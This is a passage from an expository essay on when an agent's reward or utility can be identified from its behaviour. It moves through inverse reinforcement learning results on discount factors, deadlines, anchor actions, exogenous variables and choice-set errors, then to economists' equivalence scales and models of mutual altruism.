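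In practice, the condition must hold by a margin. Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89 satisfy it for the two cats, but under the reward with $v = (10,0)$ the less patient cat would head for B 81.6% of the time instead of 80%, a difference that would take thousands of hours of observation to detect. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin, based on how far the matrix is from losing rank, that guarantees the condition holds despite errors of a given size.

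An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment does not need to identify the reward uniquely. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the agent's policies in the first two environments predicts its policy in the third correctly if and only if observing the agent there would add no information about the reward.

### Behaviour before a deadline

A task that ends at a known time can provide the extra information within a single environment. Suppose the cat's owner takes it away at six o'clock, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on which room it was in. In the last hour, the three cats therefore act on immediate rewards alone and differ as sharply as they did when the door was shut. An hour earlier, all three head for B 80% of the time. Comparing each cat's choices in the last two hours shows how much it cares about where it ends up, provided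 its reward doesn't change over time.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the reward of an entropy-regularised agent in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. It also gives efficient algorithms for testing whether an environment meets these conditions. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to any known reward at the end of the task.

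If the agent can remain in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps, then any task of at least $d + 1$ steps identifies the reward up to a constant. The cat can stay where it is and reach the other room in one step, so two hours are enough. The ability to stay matters because it lets the agent reach the same state at different times. Suppose instead that a night watchman alternates between a round of the building and a period at the desk, whatever he does. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward on his rounds and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every reward at the desk changes none of his choices, because every plan passes through the two kinds of state in the same order.

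When transitions are random, it is still enough that the agent can stay in the starting state and reach every other state, provided that in every state it has at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. In all these cases, the observer needs to know the deadline and see many runs of the task, because the agent may act differently at every step.

### A learner that chooses the environment

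An observer can also learn more by choosing the agent's environments, as a psychologist might rebuild a mouse's maze. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study this approach for an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They show that experiments can determine the reward up to its scale and origin, provided the agent is not indifferent. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, because it would make the agent indifferent and so be consistent with any behavior.

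Their first algorithm lets the learner set any transition probabilities. It begins with a knockout tournament to find the state with the highest reward. The learner pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is forever or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates. A similar tournament finds the state with the lowest reward.

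The learner then measures every other state against these two. In each state $s$, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1 - \alpha$. If it gambles, $s$ is worth no more than the gamble, and the learner raises $\alpha$ next time. If it stays, the learner lowers $\alpha$. Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every state at once. The same method measured the traveller's utility for the bus, with the best and worst outcomes fixing the scale. With 1,000 states, about 30 experiments determine every reward to within a thousandth of the gap between the best state and the worst.

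Hardly anyone has that much control over an environment. Amin and Singh's second algorithm chooses from a fixed list of environments, such as the mazes a psychologist can make by adding and removing walls. At each step it calculates, for each environment, the smallest number of remaining candidate rewards that the agent's behaviour could rule out, and picks the environment where that number is largest. They prove that this rule needs more experiments than the best possible strategy by only a logarithmic factor. Cao and colleagues note that this paper and Amin and Singh's 2017 follow-up with Nan Jiang both recover a state-only reward up to scale and origin from suitably chosen environments.

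For an entropy-regularised agent, two well-chosen environments are typically enough, because how often it takes each action shows how strong its preferences are. The matrix in the rank condition contains only discount factors and transition probabilities, so a researcher can use the condition to compare possible second environments before collecting any demonstrations there.

Both approaches assume that the agent understands every new environment. A mouse that hasn't yet learned where the new walls are may take a long route to the food, and the learner would wrongly conclude that the mouse likes the places along the way.

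### Assumptions that could be true of the agent

Often nobody can change the environment, so the observer has to rely on assumptions about the reward. Some of these are factual claims about the agent and could be false.

A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Being in a room is then worth the same to the cat whether it is about to stay or leave. The two actions differ only in the future value they lead to, so the logarithm of the odds of heading for B, 1.39, must equal $0.9\,(v(B) - v(A))$. This gives $v(B) - v(A) = 1.54$, so an hour in B is worth 1.54 more than an hour in A. The observer has identified the reward up to a constant from one cat in one environment.

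The data can contradict this assumption, because the equation has to hold in both rooms. If the cat headed for B more often from one room than from the other, no state-only reward would fit. But a good fit wouldn't show that the assumption is true, because the reward with $v = (0,0)$ depends on the action and leads to the same behaviour. The cat's owner could tell the difference by shutting the door. A cat with a state-only reward would then be indifferent between its two actions, while the cat with $v = (0,0)$ would still try to leave A 80% of the time.

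Cao and colleagues show when a state-only reward, if one exists, is unique. In deterministic environments, the states must all be *linked*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from some earlier state by choosing different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. Rolland and colleagues point out that the general version of this condition is the same as the one for two discount factors. So in an environment where a second discount factor would identify any reward, a single policy identifies a state-only reward.

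The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so that only the weights are unknown. Rolland and colleagues tried this with a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital and its productivity. Investment doesn't affect productivity, so observing the firm in two environments could not identify an unrestricted reward. The researchers then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital after depreciation, and new investment. The same two environments now identified all three weights, with no additive constant left undetermined, because no combination of these features adds the same amount to every reward. An analyst who left out something the firm cared about, such as its reputation, could get precise but wrong weights.

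Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that may change over time, where the ambiguity is greatest. They try two assumptions. The first is that the reward rarely changes, as when a commuter starts to dislike cycling after a fall in January but otherwise keeps the same tastes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period as long as a constant reward can explain the behaviour, and they prove that it finds the fewest possible changes. The second is that the reward at every time depends on the same few features, which the observer doesn't know in advance. This requires finding a low-rank matrix, a problem they solve approximately.

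Shehab and colleagues assume that an agent's tastes changed as few times as the data allow, and they justify this by appeal to Occam's razor. This is a stronger claim than that tastes seldom change, which may well be true. Even the smallest number of changes may not identify a single reward, and if several constant rewards explain the same period, the algorithm just picks one.

### Setting one action's reward in advance

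Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by choosing one action in each state, called the *anchor action*, and setting its reward in advance, often to zero. In a model of shopping, for example, the anchor might be buying nothing. This gives $n$ additional equations, exactly as many as there are free numbers in $v$. If the anchor action $a_0$ has a reward of zero in every state, the formula for the reward becomes

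$$v(s) = -\lambda \log \pi(a_0|s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a_0)\,v(s'),$$

which has a single solution. The other rewards follow from $v$.

Setting an action's reward in one state would be harmless, since it would only fix the constant, but setting it in every state is a substantial assumption about how the states compare. An analyst who gives the bus a reward of zero in all weathers assumes that the commuter enjoys a bus ride equally in sunshine and in rain.

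Under each of the four rewards in the table, the cat heads for B exactly 80% of the time while the door is open. The last column gives the chance that it would try to leave room A if the door were shut.

| Assumption | A, switch | A, stay | B, stay | B, switch | Tries the shut door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v = (0,0)$ | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| Reward depends only on the room (A set to 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 50% |
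| Switching earns 0 | 0 | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 67% |
| Staying earns 0 | 13.86 | 0 | 0 | −13.86 | over 99.999% |

An analyst might give staying put a reward of zero, since the cat isn't doing anything. The cat would then seem to want strongly to leave A and to be equally opposed to leaving B. Giving switching a reward of zero instead makes the cat's preferences look mild. The original behaviour doesn't favour either assumption.

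Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even though the model fits the observed choices perfectly, and the model may predict choices in a changed environment incorrectly. The warning also applies to machine learning, because the two fields use the same mathematical model.

An anchor action lets economists identify every other reward exactly, without guessing a formula for how reward depends on the state. It can also reduce computation. Rawat and Rust describe a standard estimation method that solves $K + 1$ large systems of equations when rewards have $K$ features. With an anchor action, it solves only one.

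Sometimes there are good reasons to believe the assumption. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that an outside option may reasonably have an immediate reward of zero. They also extend the method so that the analyst can fix a weighted average of the rewards in each state instead of the reward of a single action. Instead of guessing this average, the analyst could take it from other data, such as a survey that asked commuters how much they enjoyed their journeys in each kind of weather.

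Some questions can be answered without an anchor. As the previous section explained, all the rewards consistent with a noisy agent's behaviour give the same difference in value between any two policies in the original environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that this remains true if some actions are removed, as long as the discount factor and the consequences of the remaining actions stay the same. An analyst could therefore work out how much reward the commuter would lose in a bus strike without assuming anything about how pleasant the bus is, because the strike removes an action but doesn't change the consequences of cycling. A rustproof chain would change those consequences, so the estimate of its benefit would depend on the anchor.

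### Conventions for choosing one reward

Other methods choose a reward from the set without claiming that the agent is likely to have it. *Maximum-margin* methods, which include Ng and Russell's heuristic, choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. Shehab and colleagues compare this to the economic idea of opportunity cost, since it maximises what the agent would lose by choosing differently. But the agent may prefer its choice only slightly. Ng and Russell's version also penalises large rewards, which favours reward functions that are zero in most states.

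Amin and Singh tested this rule on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They tried 100 mazes, one at a time, with ten strengths of the penalty. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the rule's estimate of the reward was off by more than 5 on average for at least one square.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can be an assumption about the expert's reward or a convention. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward model to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitator's, is often used to find a state-only reward. According to Shehab and colleagues, the aim is a reward that carries over well to other environments. An engineer may have good reason to want such a reward even if the expert's real reward depends on the action.

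Bayesian methods start with a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each reward is before seeing any behaviour, and update it as the data come in. They rule out rewards that don't fit the behaviour, but two rewards that lead to the same policy give each observation the same probability, so the data can't change their relative plausibility. If an analyst starts out thinking the cat's reward is three times as likely to have $v = (0,0)$ as $v = (10,0)$, they will still think so however long they watch the cat with the door open. Rolland and colleagues list both Bayesian and maximum-margin methods among those that don't guarantee finding the true reward.

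A Bayesian method reports the remaining uncertainty if the analyst keeps the whole range of plausible rewards instead of just the most likely one. How useful that range is depends on where the prior came from. If the analyst has studied many similar cats with the door both open and shut, the prior contains evidence about this one. A prior chosen to make the calculations easy does not, and watching the cat longer with the door open will not supply that evidence.

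## What can be learned about things the agent treats as fixed?

We cannot infer how much worse the commuter finds a wet day than a dry one from their choices on wet mornings, because they cannot control whether it rains. The same problem arises whenever an agent cares about something it cannot control, and most of the remedies in the previous section do not solve it.

### Heating for one or for two

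Suppose somebody sets the heating to low or high every evening. They are alone on some evenings and have a guest on others, and they don't control which. The first row of the table gives their utilities. The second row subtracts 10 from both utilities for evenings with a guest.

| Utility function | Alone, low | Alone, high | Guest, low | Guest, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
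| Second | 3 | 1 | −6 | −1 |

Under both functions, low is worth 2 more than high when the person is alone, and high is worth 5 more than low when the guest is there. An optimal agent therefore makes the same choices under both. An entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$ also behaves the same way under both, choosing low on about 88% of evenings alone and high on about 99% of evenings with the guest. But the best evening alone is worth 3, while the best evening with the guest is worth 9 under the first function and −1 under the second, so a person with the first function welcomes guests and a person with the second avoids them.

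More generally, let $x$ be what the agent chooses and $z$ what it takes as given. For any function $b$, the utilities $u(x,z)$ and $u(x,z) + b(z)$ predict the same choices of $x$, because $b(z)$ adds the same amount to every option available given $z$. The choices therefore reveal the agent's conditional utility but not $b$, which is part of its comprehensive utility. In the example, subtracting more than 6 from the guest values turns a person who likes company into one who doesn't.

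An optimal agent reveals even less. Dividing both guest values by 10 gives 0.4 and 0.9. The agent still prefers high to low, but an evening with the guest is now worth less than a good evening alone. Even if the agent also chooses between gambles over the heating, $a(z)u(x,z) + b(z)$ fits its choices as well as $u(x,z)$, with a separate scale $a(z)$ and origin $b(z)$ for each value of $z$. A noisy agent reveals the scale if the observer knows $\lambda$ and $\lambda$ is the same with and without the guest.

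The economists' anchor action gives an answer here, but it depends on which action the analyst picks. If low heating earns zero in both situations, high heating earns −2 alone and 5 with the guest, so the person seems to like company. If high heating earns zero instead, low heating earns 2 alone and −5 with the guest. The best evening alone is then worth 2 and the best evening with the guest 0, so the same person seems to prefer solitude.

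### Preferences that stay the same in every situation

One might hope that simpler preferences would help. The guest reverses the person's ranking of low and high, but many preferences don't depend on circumstances in this way. Decision theorists call $x$ *utility independent* of $z$ if the agent ranks gambles over $x$ in the same way whatever the value of $z$. This is a form of separable preferences. Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, cite the standard result that it holds exactly when the preferences have a utility function of the form

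$$u(x,z) = f(z) + g(z)\,h(x), \qquad g(z) > 0.$$

In one example, an agent assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being healthy and poor, 1 to being ill and wealthy, and 0 to being ill and poor. The agent prefers wealth to poverty whether it is healthy or ill, so wealth is utility independent of health. An observer who has watched the agent make decisions about money while healthy can predict which gambles over money it would prefer when ill.

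None of this shows how much the agent values health. Setting $h$ to 0 for poverty and 1 for wealth gives $f = 2$ and $g = 3$ when the agent is healthy, and $f = 0$ and $g = 1$ when it is ill. Changing the healthy agent's $f$ from 2 to −10 doesn't change any of its decisions about money, but it would now rather be ill. Utility independence lets a learner apply a ranking of options from one situation to another, but doesn't show which situation the agent prefers.

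### Rewards that no action affects

In a Markov decision process, the thing the agent takes as given is an exogenous variable. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define one by splitting the state into $z$ and everything else, $e$, and requiring that

$$P(z',e'|z,e,a) = P(z'|z)\,P(e'|z,e,a).$$

The next value of $z$ depends only on its current value, but $z$ can still affect other variables. For example, rain can rust a chain, but the rust doesn't affect whether it rains.

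Now add a term $b(z)$ to the reward. Its total discounted contribution, starting from $z$, is

$$B(z) = b(z) + \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z'|z)\,B(z').$$

This equation contains no action, so the new term adds $B(z)$ to the return of every policy from that starting point and to the long-run value $Q$ of every action. Optimal and entropy-regularised agents therefore both behave as they did before.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a guest the day after an evening alone, a guest has a 50% chance of staying another evening, and the discount factor is 0.9. Subtracting 10 from the reward on every evening with a guest lowers the return of every heating plan by 24.7 if the person starts alone and by 38.4 if they start with a guest, so the ranking of the plans does not change.

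Rearranging the equation gives $b(z) = B(z) - \gamma \sum_{z'} P(z'|z)\,B(z')$, which has the same form as the terms that $v$ contributes to the reward in Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues. The new term is therefore a case of potential shaping, but one that is particularly hard to rule out. A second environment distinguished the cats because a reward built to fit the first environment usually fails in the second, but a reward of $b(z)$ fits every environment. The losses shrink to 2.4 and 14.1 if the discount factor falls to 0.5, and they change again if guests start coming more often, but in both cases they remain the same for every plan.

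A deadline doesn't help either, because on the last evening the person still chooses only the heating. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state doesn't help, since $b(z)$ already satisfies that assumption.

Dietterich and colleagues studied these rewards because they slow ordinary reinforcement learning. One of their examples is a mobile phone network whose controller loses a point for every customer with a slow connection. Demand varies with news, special events and traffic accidents, so the controller needs many trials to tell whether a good hour came from its own settings or from a lull in demand. They prove that if the reward is the sum of an exogenous part and a remainder, the value function splits in the same way, and any policy that is optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole reward. An engineer can therefore drop the exogenous part. This reduces their bound on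 the number of trials needed to evaluate a policy, unless the two parts tend to move in opposite directions strongly enough to cancel much of each other's variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023) develops the same decomposition.

An observer watching an agent cannot recover anything that an engineer could safely discard when training it, for the same reason. Dietterich and colleagues also give algorithms that search recorded transitions for unlabelled exogenous variables. An observer could use these to identify in advance some of what they will be unable to recover, provided the records cover enough different actions to show that actions do not affect those variables.

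### Firms and wind

Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts identifies the reward when the state includes an exogenous variable. They also ran two simulations to measure how far the equations fall short of identifying it. The first used the investment model from the previous section, where the firm's productivity is the exogenous variable. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the model has 400 states, so the value functions for two environments contain 800 unknowns. Productivity shocks were twice as large in one environment as in the other. The resulting equations had rank 552, but identifying the reward up to a constant would have required rank 799.

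That leaves 248 free numbers. Twenty of them, one for each productivity level, come from rewards that depend only on productivity. The firm's owners would invest the same way whether or not they enjoyed good times for their own sake. Others arise because capital works the same way in both environments, so shaping the reward by any function of capital alone fits both. This freedom did not harm prediction when the researchers made the shocks 15 times larger than in the more volatile environment. Every reward that fitted the first two environments still gave the right investment policy.

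No combination of the three features that identified the firm's reward in the previous section depends on productivity alone. The choice of features therefore set $b$ to zero before the analysis began, which may be reasonable for a firm that cares only about profit.

The second simulation was a grid of 100 squares with a wind that pushed the agent one step downwind after each move. The wind's direction was part of the state, and the simulation drew a new direction at every step. Rolland and colleagues added experts one at a time, each in an environment with different chances for the wind directions. The range of possible rewards narrowed until there were four experts, and adding more did not narrow it further. The reward was still not identifiable, but it could now be used to predict the optimal policy under wind patterns that none of the experts had faced.

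Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number four is related to the number of wind directions. The simulation had 400 states, or four wind directions for each square. Once an observer has seen four sufficiently different sets of probabilities for four directions, any fifth set is a weighted combination of them, which supports the conjecture. The observer could learn more from additional experts about how the agent copes with wind, up to a point, but never whether it prefers a north wind to a south wind.

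### What a child costs

Economists met this problem when they tried to compare the welfare of families of different sizes. Governments use equivalence scales to set poverty lines and measure inequality, and estimating the scales from what households buy would be convenient. Robert Pollak and Terence Wales argued in 1979 that this is impossible. A household's number of children is already settled when it chooses what to buy, so family size corresponds to $z$.

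Suppose an analyst measures the welfare of a childless couple by its income $y$ and the welfare of a couple with one child by $y/1.4$. The family then needs 40% more income to be as well off. Another analyst uses $y/0.9$ for the family, perhaps because the child makes the parents happy, and concludes that it needs 10% less. Both analysts rank the baskets of goods each household could buy in the same way, so they predict the same purchases, and purchase data can't show which of them is right. They also can't settle the question by calling two households equally well off when they reach the same indifference curve (a set of baskets that a buyer likes equally). *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power* (Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel, 2006) points out that households of different composition have different preferences, and so have no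 indifference curves in common.

According to *Unique equivalence scales estimation and implications for distributional analysis*, Richard Blundell and Arthur Lewbel in 1991 split the equivalence scale into a relative scale, which demand data can identify, and an absolute scale, which they cannot. Suppose the price of milk rises, and the childless couple needs 1% more income to stay as well off as before while the family needs 4% more. Purchases can reveal both figures because each compares a household with itself. They therefore show that the equivalence scale has risen by about 3%, but not whether it rose from 1.4 to 1.44 or from 0.9 to 0.93.

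Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed in 1993 that a further assumption can supply the starting point. They call it *equivalence-scale exactness* in *Adult-equivalence scales and the economic implementation of interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Under this assumption, the scale at given prices is the same for rich and poor. If a family with an income of 42,000 is as well off as a couple with 30,000, then a family with 84,000 is as well off as a couple with 60,000.

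An analyst can plot the share of income that childless couples spend on food against the logarithm of their income. Under exactness, the curve for families with a child has the same shape, shifted sideways by the logarithm of the scale and up or down by a fixed amount. If the curve bends, the analyst can find the sideways shift by lining up the bends. If the curves for all goods are straight lines, a sideways shift can't be distinguished from a vertical one, and the method fails.

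Exactness combines a claim about what people buy with a claim about which households are equally well off. Purchases can refute the first claim, since the two curves may turn out to have different shapes. The second amounts to assuming that households with matching spending patterns have equal welfare, which purchases cannot test, so an analyst who accepts it has chosen a value for $b$ on other grounds.

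The choice has practical consequences. *Demographic Demand Systems with Application to Equivalence Scales Estimation and Inequality Analysis* (Blacklow, Nicholas and Ray, 2008) assumes that the equivalence scale does not depend on the level of welfare, estimates it from the spending of 29,463 Australian households, and uses it to measure how price changes affected inequality. A different assumption might have produced different figures from the same purchases. *On estimating the cost of characteristics indices from consumer demand analysis* (2003) tried a replacement for exactness that requires preferences to change over time in the same way for every type of household. British household data contradicted it.

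Browning and colleagues instead ask how much income a person living alone would need to reach the same indifference curve over goods that they reach as a member of a household. This compares one person's consumption in two living arrangements, so it needs no common unit of welfare for different people. It also deliberately omits $b$. Their example is life insurance that would let a widow maintain her material standard of living but would not compensate her for grief. They note that juries in wrongful death cases likewise assess the loss of living standards separately from pain and suffering.

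The economist Kapteyn notes that the missing term is a problem for an analyst who wants to measure welfare, but not for one who only wants to derive demand.

### Unavailable, overlooked or declined

All these results assume that the observer knows what the agent can change. In practice the observer has to guess. If the person with the thermostat spends an evening alone, perhaps nobody was free to visit, perhaps the person never thought of inviting anyone, or perhaps they thought about it and decided they would rather be alone.

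Being alone is direct evidence about $b$ only if the person chose it. Suppose the person can invite a guest at no cost and chooses between the four combinations of company and heating with $\lambda = 1$. With the first utility function, the person would have company on 99.7% of evenings, and with the second, on 1.6%. A single evening alone therefore multiplies the odds of the second function over the first by about 350. But if nobody could have come, the person would have been alone under either function, so the evening should not change the observer's opinion. An observer who wrongly assumes that an invitation was possible will become almost certain, after one or two evenings, that a sociable person dislikes company.

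*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches their eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet on the shelf. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

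In their experiments, a simulated person chose the best route across a grid from a limited set, and a robot inferred the person's reward from that route while assuming a different set. The true reward penalised time and lava and gave a bonus for reaching the goal. The researchers measured *regret*, the true reward the robot lost by acting on this inference instead of one made with the correct set. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. This excluded a route that avoided the lava completely. The robot assumed the person had considered that route and rejected it, and its regret was 0.67.

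They also ran 24 trials for each of several kinds of mismatch. In most trials the mistake did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter, and the median regret was zero for every kind. The worst results came when the robot's set included the best route, which the person's set lacked, but left out some routes the person had. The mean regret was then 2.06, and regret reached 24.7 in one trial. In such cases, the person may pick the less bad of two bad routes, and that route may be the worst one in the robot's set. The robot then concludes the opposite of the truth, that the person wants to spend as long as possible in the lava.

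When the robot's set contained all of the person's routes plus a better one the person lacked, the mean regret was only 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards assuming people have many options. This makes sense if the main danger is leaving out something the person could do. It is poor advice for a variable the person cannot change, because adding the imaginary invitation to the set makes a sociable person look unsociable. The researchers also drew most of their sets at random, and they acknowledge that real people's options do not arise that way.

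The opposite mistake is to treat a refusal as a constraint. An observer who believes that the person has no influence over guests will ignore a hundred evenings on which the person chose to stay in alone, and will leave $b$ undetermined even though those evenings were evidence about it. If a household assistant then assumed that $b$ was zero, it might start inviting people for someone who had decided against it every evening.

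If a person doesn't invite a guest because they can't, or because they never thought of it, we learn nothing about $b$. But the two cases predict different responses to a reminder. A reminder changes nothing if the person's friends are all away. If the idea hadn't occurred to them, it adds an option, and what they do next is informative about $b$.

### Choices that put the fixed thing at stake

Kapteyn calls additional information the most obvious solution to an identification problem. Here that information has to come from choices that affect $z$, or from choices between gambles with different probabilities for the values of $z$.

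Suppose the person can invite the guest, but the trouble of doing so lowers their utility by $c$. The best evening alone is worth 3, and the best evening with the guest is worth $9 + b - c$, where $b$ is the unknown amount added to the guest values. An optimal agent that considers inviting the guest does so when $c$ is less than $6 + b$. If the person stops inviting guests once the trouble exceeds 2, then $b = -4$, so they like company, but less than the first utility function implies. To calculate $b$, the observer must measure the trouble and the heating in the same units, and know how the heating utilities with and without the guest compare apart from $b$.

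If the agent has even partial control over a variable, the variable is no longer exogenous at the moment of choice, and ordinary observation of the agent's choices can begin to show how much it cares about that variable. Suppose the person has one opportunity to raise tomorrow's chance of a guest from 20% to 60%, after which guests come and go as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 10 from the reward on evenings with a guest lowers the long-run value of taking that opportunity by 4.9 relative to letting it pass. For a noisy agent with $\lambda = 1$, this reduces the odds of taking it by a factor of about 140.

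Gambles can reveal $b$ even if the person never controls the guest directly. Suppose the person can have an evening alone with low heating for certain, which is worth 3. The alternative is a gamble with a probability $p$ of an evening with the guest and otherwise an evening alone, with high heating in either case. The gamble is worth $p(9 + b) + (1-p)$, so if the person is indifferent,

$$b = \frac{2}{p} - 8.$$

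If the person is indifferent at $p = 1/4$, $b$ is zero, and if they are indifferent at $p = 1/2$, $b$ is −4. If they refuse the gamble even when the guest is certain to come, $b$ is below −6 and they prefer to be alone.

A choice can reveal $b$ only if its options differ in the chance of a guest, so a gamble over the heating after the guest has arrived does not reveal it. Bacchus and Grove compare a gamble that makes all four combinations of health and wealth equally likely with one that gives an even chance of having both or neither. The expected utilities are 2 and 2.5, so the agent prefers the second gamble. But the chance of being healthy is one half in both gambles, so adding any amount to the utility of health changes both expected utilities equally. The preference shows that health and wealth are worth more in combination, but not whether the agent would rather be healthy.

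Nobody can offer the commuter a gamble over tomorrow's weather, but an employer can offer them a job in a drier city. If the commuter knows the city is drier and takes the job at a lower salary, the move as a whole is worth at least the pay cut to them. To attribute that amount to the rain, the observer would also have to know what the commuter thinks of the new job, the new city and the friends they left behind.

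## Can behaviour show how much an agent cares about others?

People often care about others whose lives they cannot affect. Their choices then do not show how much they care, just as the commuter's choices do not show how much they dislike wet days. Choices that do affect someone else can reveal more, but that person may care about the agent in return, so it is not obvious what there is to measure.

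### Two people who care about each other

Anna and Beth are sisters. Write $v_1$ for what Anna gets out of her own consumption, such as her own dinner, and $v_2$ for what Beth gets out of hers. Call these their *payoffs*. Each sister's utility is her own payoff plus half of the other's utility:

$$U_1 = v_1 + 0.5\,U_2, \qquad U_2 = v_2 + 0.5\,U_1.$$

The definitions are circular, but they still have a solution. If Anna's dinner improves by 1, Beth's utility rises by 0.5 because Anna is happier, which raises Anna's by another 0.25, and so on. Anna gains 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 4/3. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the same result:

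$$U_1 = v_1 + 0.5\,v_2 + 0.25\,U_1, \quad \text{so} \quad U_1 = \frac{v_1 + 0.5\,v_2}{0.75}.$$

Dividing by 0.75 changes the scale of Anna's utility but not her ranking of outcomes, so she ranks them by $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$. She will give up anything less than half a unit of her own payoff to give Beth one unit, so an observer who can measure both payoffs can learn the weight of 0.5 from her choices. But someone whose utility was simply $v_1 + 0.5\,v_2$ would make the same choices, so the observer cannot tell whether Anna cares only about Beth's dinner or about Beth's overall happiness, which depends partly on Anna's own.

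Anna's choices don't reveal whether Beth cares about her either. If Beth gives Anna's utility a weight of $b$ instead of 0.5, Anna's utility becomes $(v_1 + 0.5\,v_2)/(1 - 0.5b)$, which ranks outcomes the same way for any $0 \le b < 2$. If Anna's choices are noisy, she chooses more decisively the more Beth cares, because the smaller denominator magnifies every difference in utility between outcomes. But an observer could explain that equally well by larger payoffs or a smaller $\lambda$.

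The sisters care about each other but can still prefer different outcomes. If only one of them can have a treat worth 3, Anna's utility is 4 if she gets it and 2 if Beth does, and Beth's utilities are the reverse. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) shows that in a similar model, two people's utilities agree on every outcome only if their payoffs already do.

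With three people, it can matter whether an agent cares about others' payoffs or their utilities. Suppose a grandmother gives her daughter's utility a weight of 0.5, and the daughter gives her own child's payoff a weight of 0.5. The grandmother then gives the child's payoff a weight of 0.25, although she cares about the child only for the daughter's sake. Another grandmother who cared directly about the daughter's and the child's payoffs, with the same weights, would make the same choices. But if the daughter stopped caring about the child, only the second grandmother would keep making sacrifices for the child.

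### When the equations have a sensible solution

Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when equations like the sisters' lead to a unique utility function over allocations, meaning over who consumes what. For two people who give each other's utility weights $a$ and $b$, the solution is

$$U_1 = \frac{v_1 + a\,v_2}{1 - ab}.$$

If neither weight is negative, this makes sense as long as $ab$ is less than 1. If both weights are 1, the equations contradict each other unless the payoffs add up to zero. If both are 2, an example that Simon and colleagues discuss, the algebra gives $U_1 = -(v_1 + 2v_2)/3$, so anything good that happens to either sister makes Anna worse off. This result is absurd because each round of shared happiness is four times as large as the one before, so the sum does not converge.

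For a larger group, the weights form a matrix $A$, with one row for each person's weights on the others, and the equations become $(I - A)U = v$. Simon and colleagues describe Bergstrom's condition as requiring all the *principal minors* of $I - A$ to be positive. A principal minor is the determinant of the matrix left after removing the rows and columns of some people, or of none, so the determinant must be positive for every subgroup as well as for the whole group.

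Suppose three friends each put a weight of 0.6 on the utility of each of the other two. Any two of them pass on their own, since $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ is positive, but all three together fail because their determinant is negative, at −0.512. If everyone's utility rises by 1, each friend gains another 1.2 from the other two's increases, and the increases keep growing.

Bergstrom shows that well-behaved systems can be studied with the theory of *dominant-diagonal* matrices. In these matrices, each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row when the units are suitably chosen. For the three friends, each person's weights on the others must therefore add up to less than 1. Bergstrom also extends the theory to infinitely many people, to cover families with no last generation in which every generation cares about the others.

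The same paper identifies which systems of equations are equivalent, meaning that they lead to the same preferences over allocations. As a simple case, changing the units of utility gives an equivalent system, so a weight on somebody's utility has no meaning until the units are fixed. For example, doubling Beth's utility doesn't change her preferences. But if $W_2 = 2U_2$, then Anna's equation becomes $U_1 = v_1 + 0.25\,W_2$, and her weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25 although she is exactly as generous as before.

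Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, object to models that put one person's utility inside another's, because two utility functions that describe Beth's preferences equally well can give Anna different preferences when put into the same formula for Anna's utility.

The choice of units can also affect predictions. Simon and colleagues make each person's weights add up to one, so Anna's utility might be half her own payoff plus half Beth's utility. If Beth is selfish, Anna then values Beth's payoff as much as her own. If Beth's utility is instead half her own payoff plus half Anna's utility, Anna values Beth's payoff only half as much as her own. In the original equations, Anna values Beth's payoff half as much as her own however much Beth cares about her. Anna's concern for Beth's utility is fixed in both models, but they give different predictions of what Anna will do if Beth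 becomes kinder.

### Why shopping doesn't reveal concern for others

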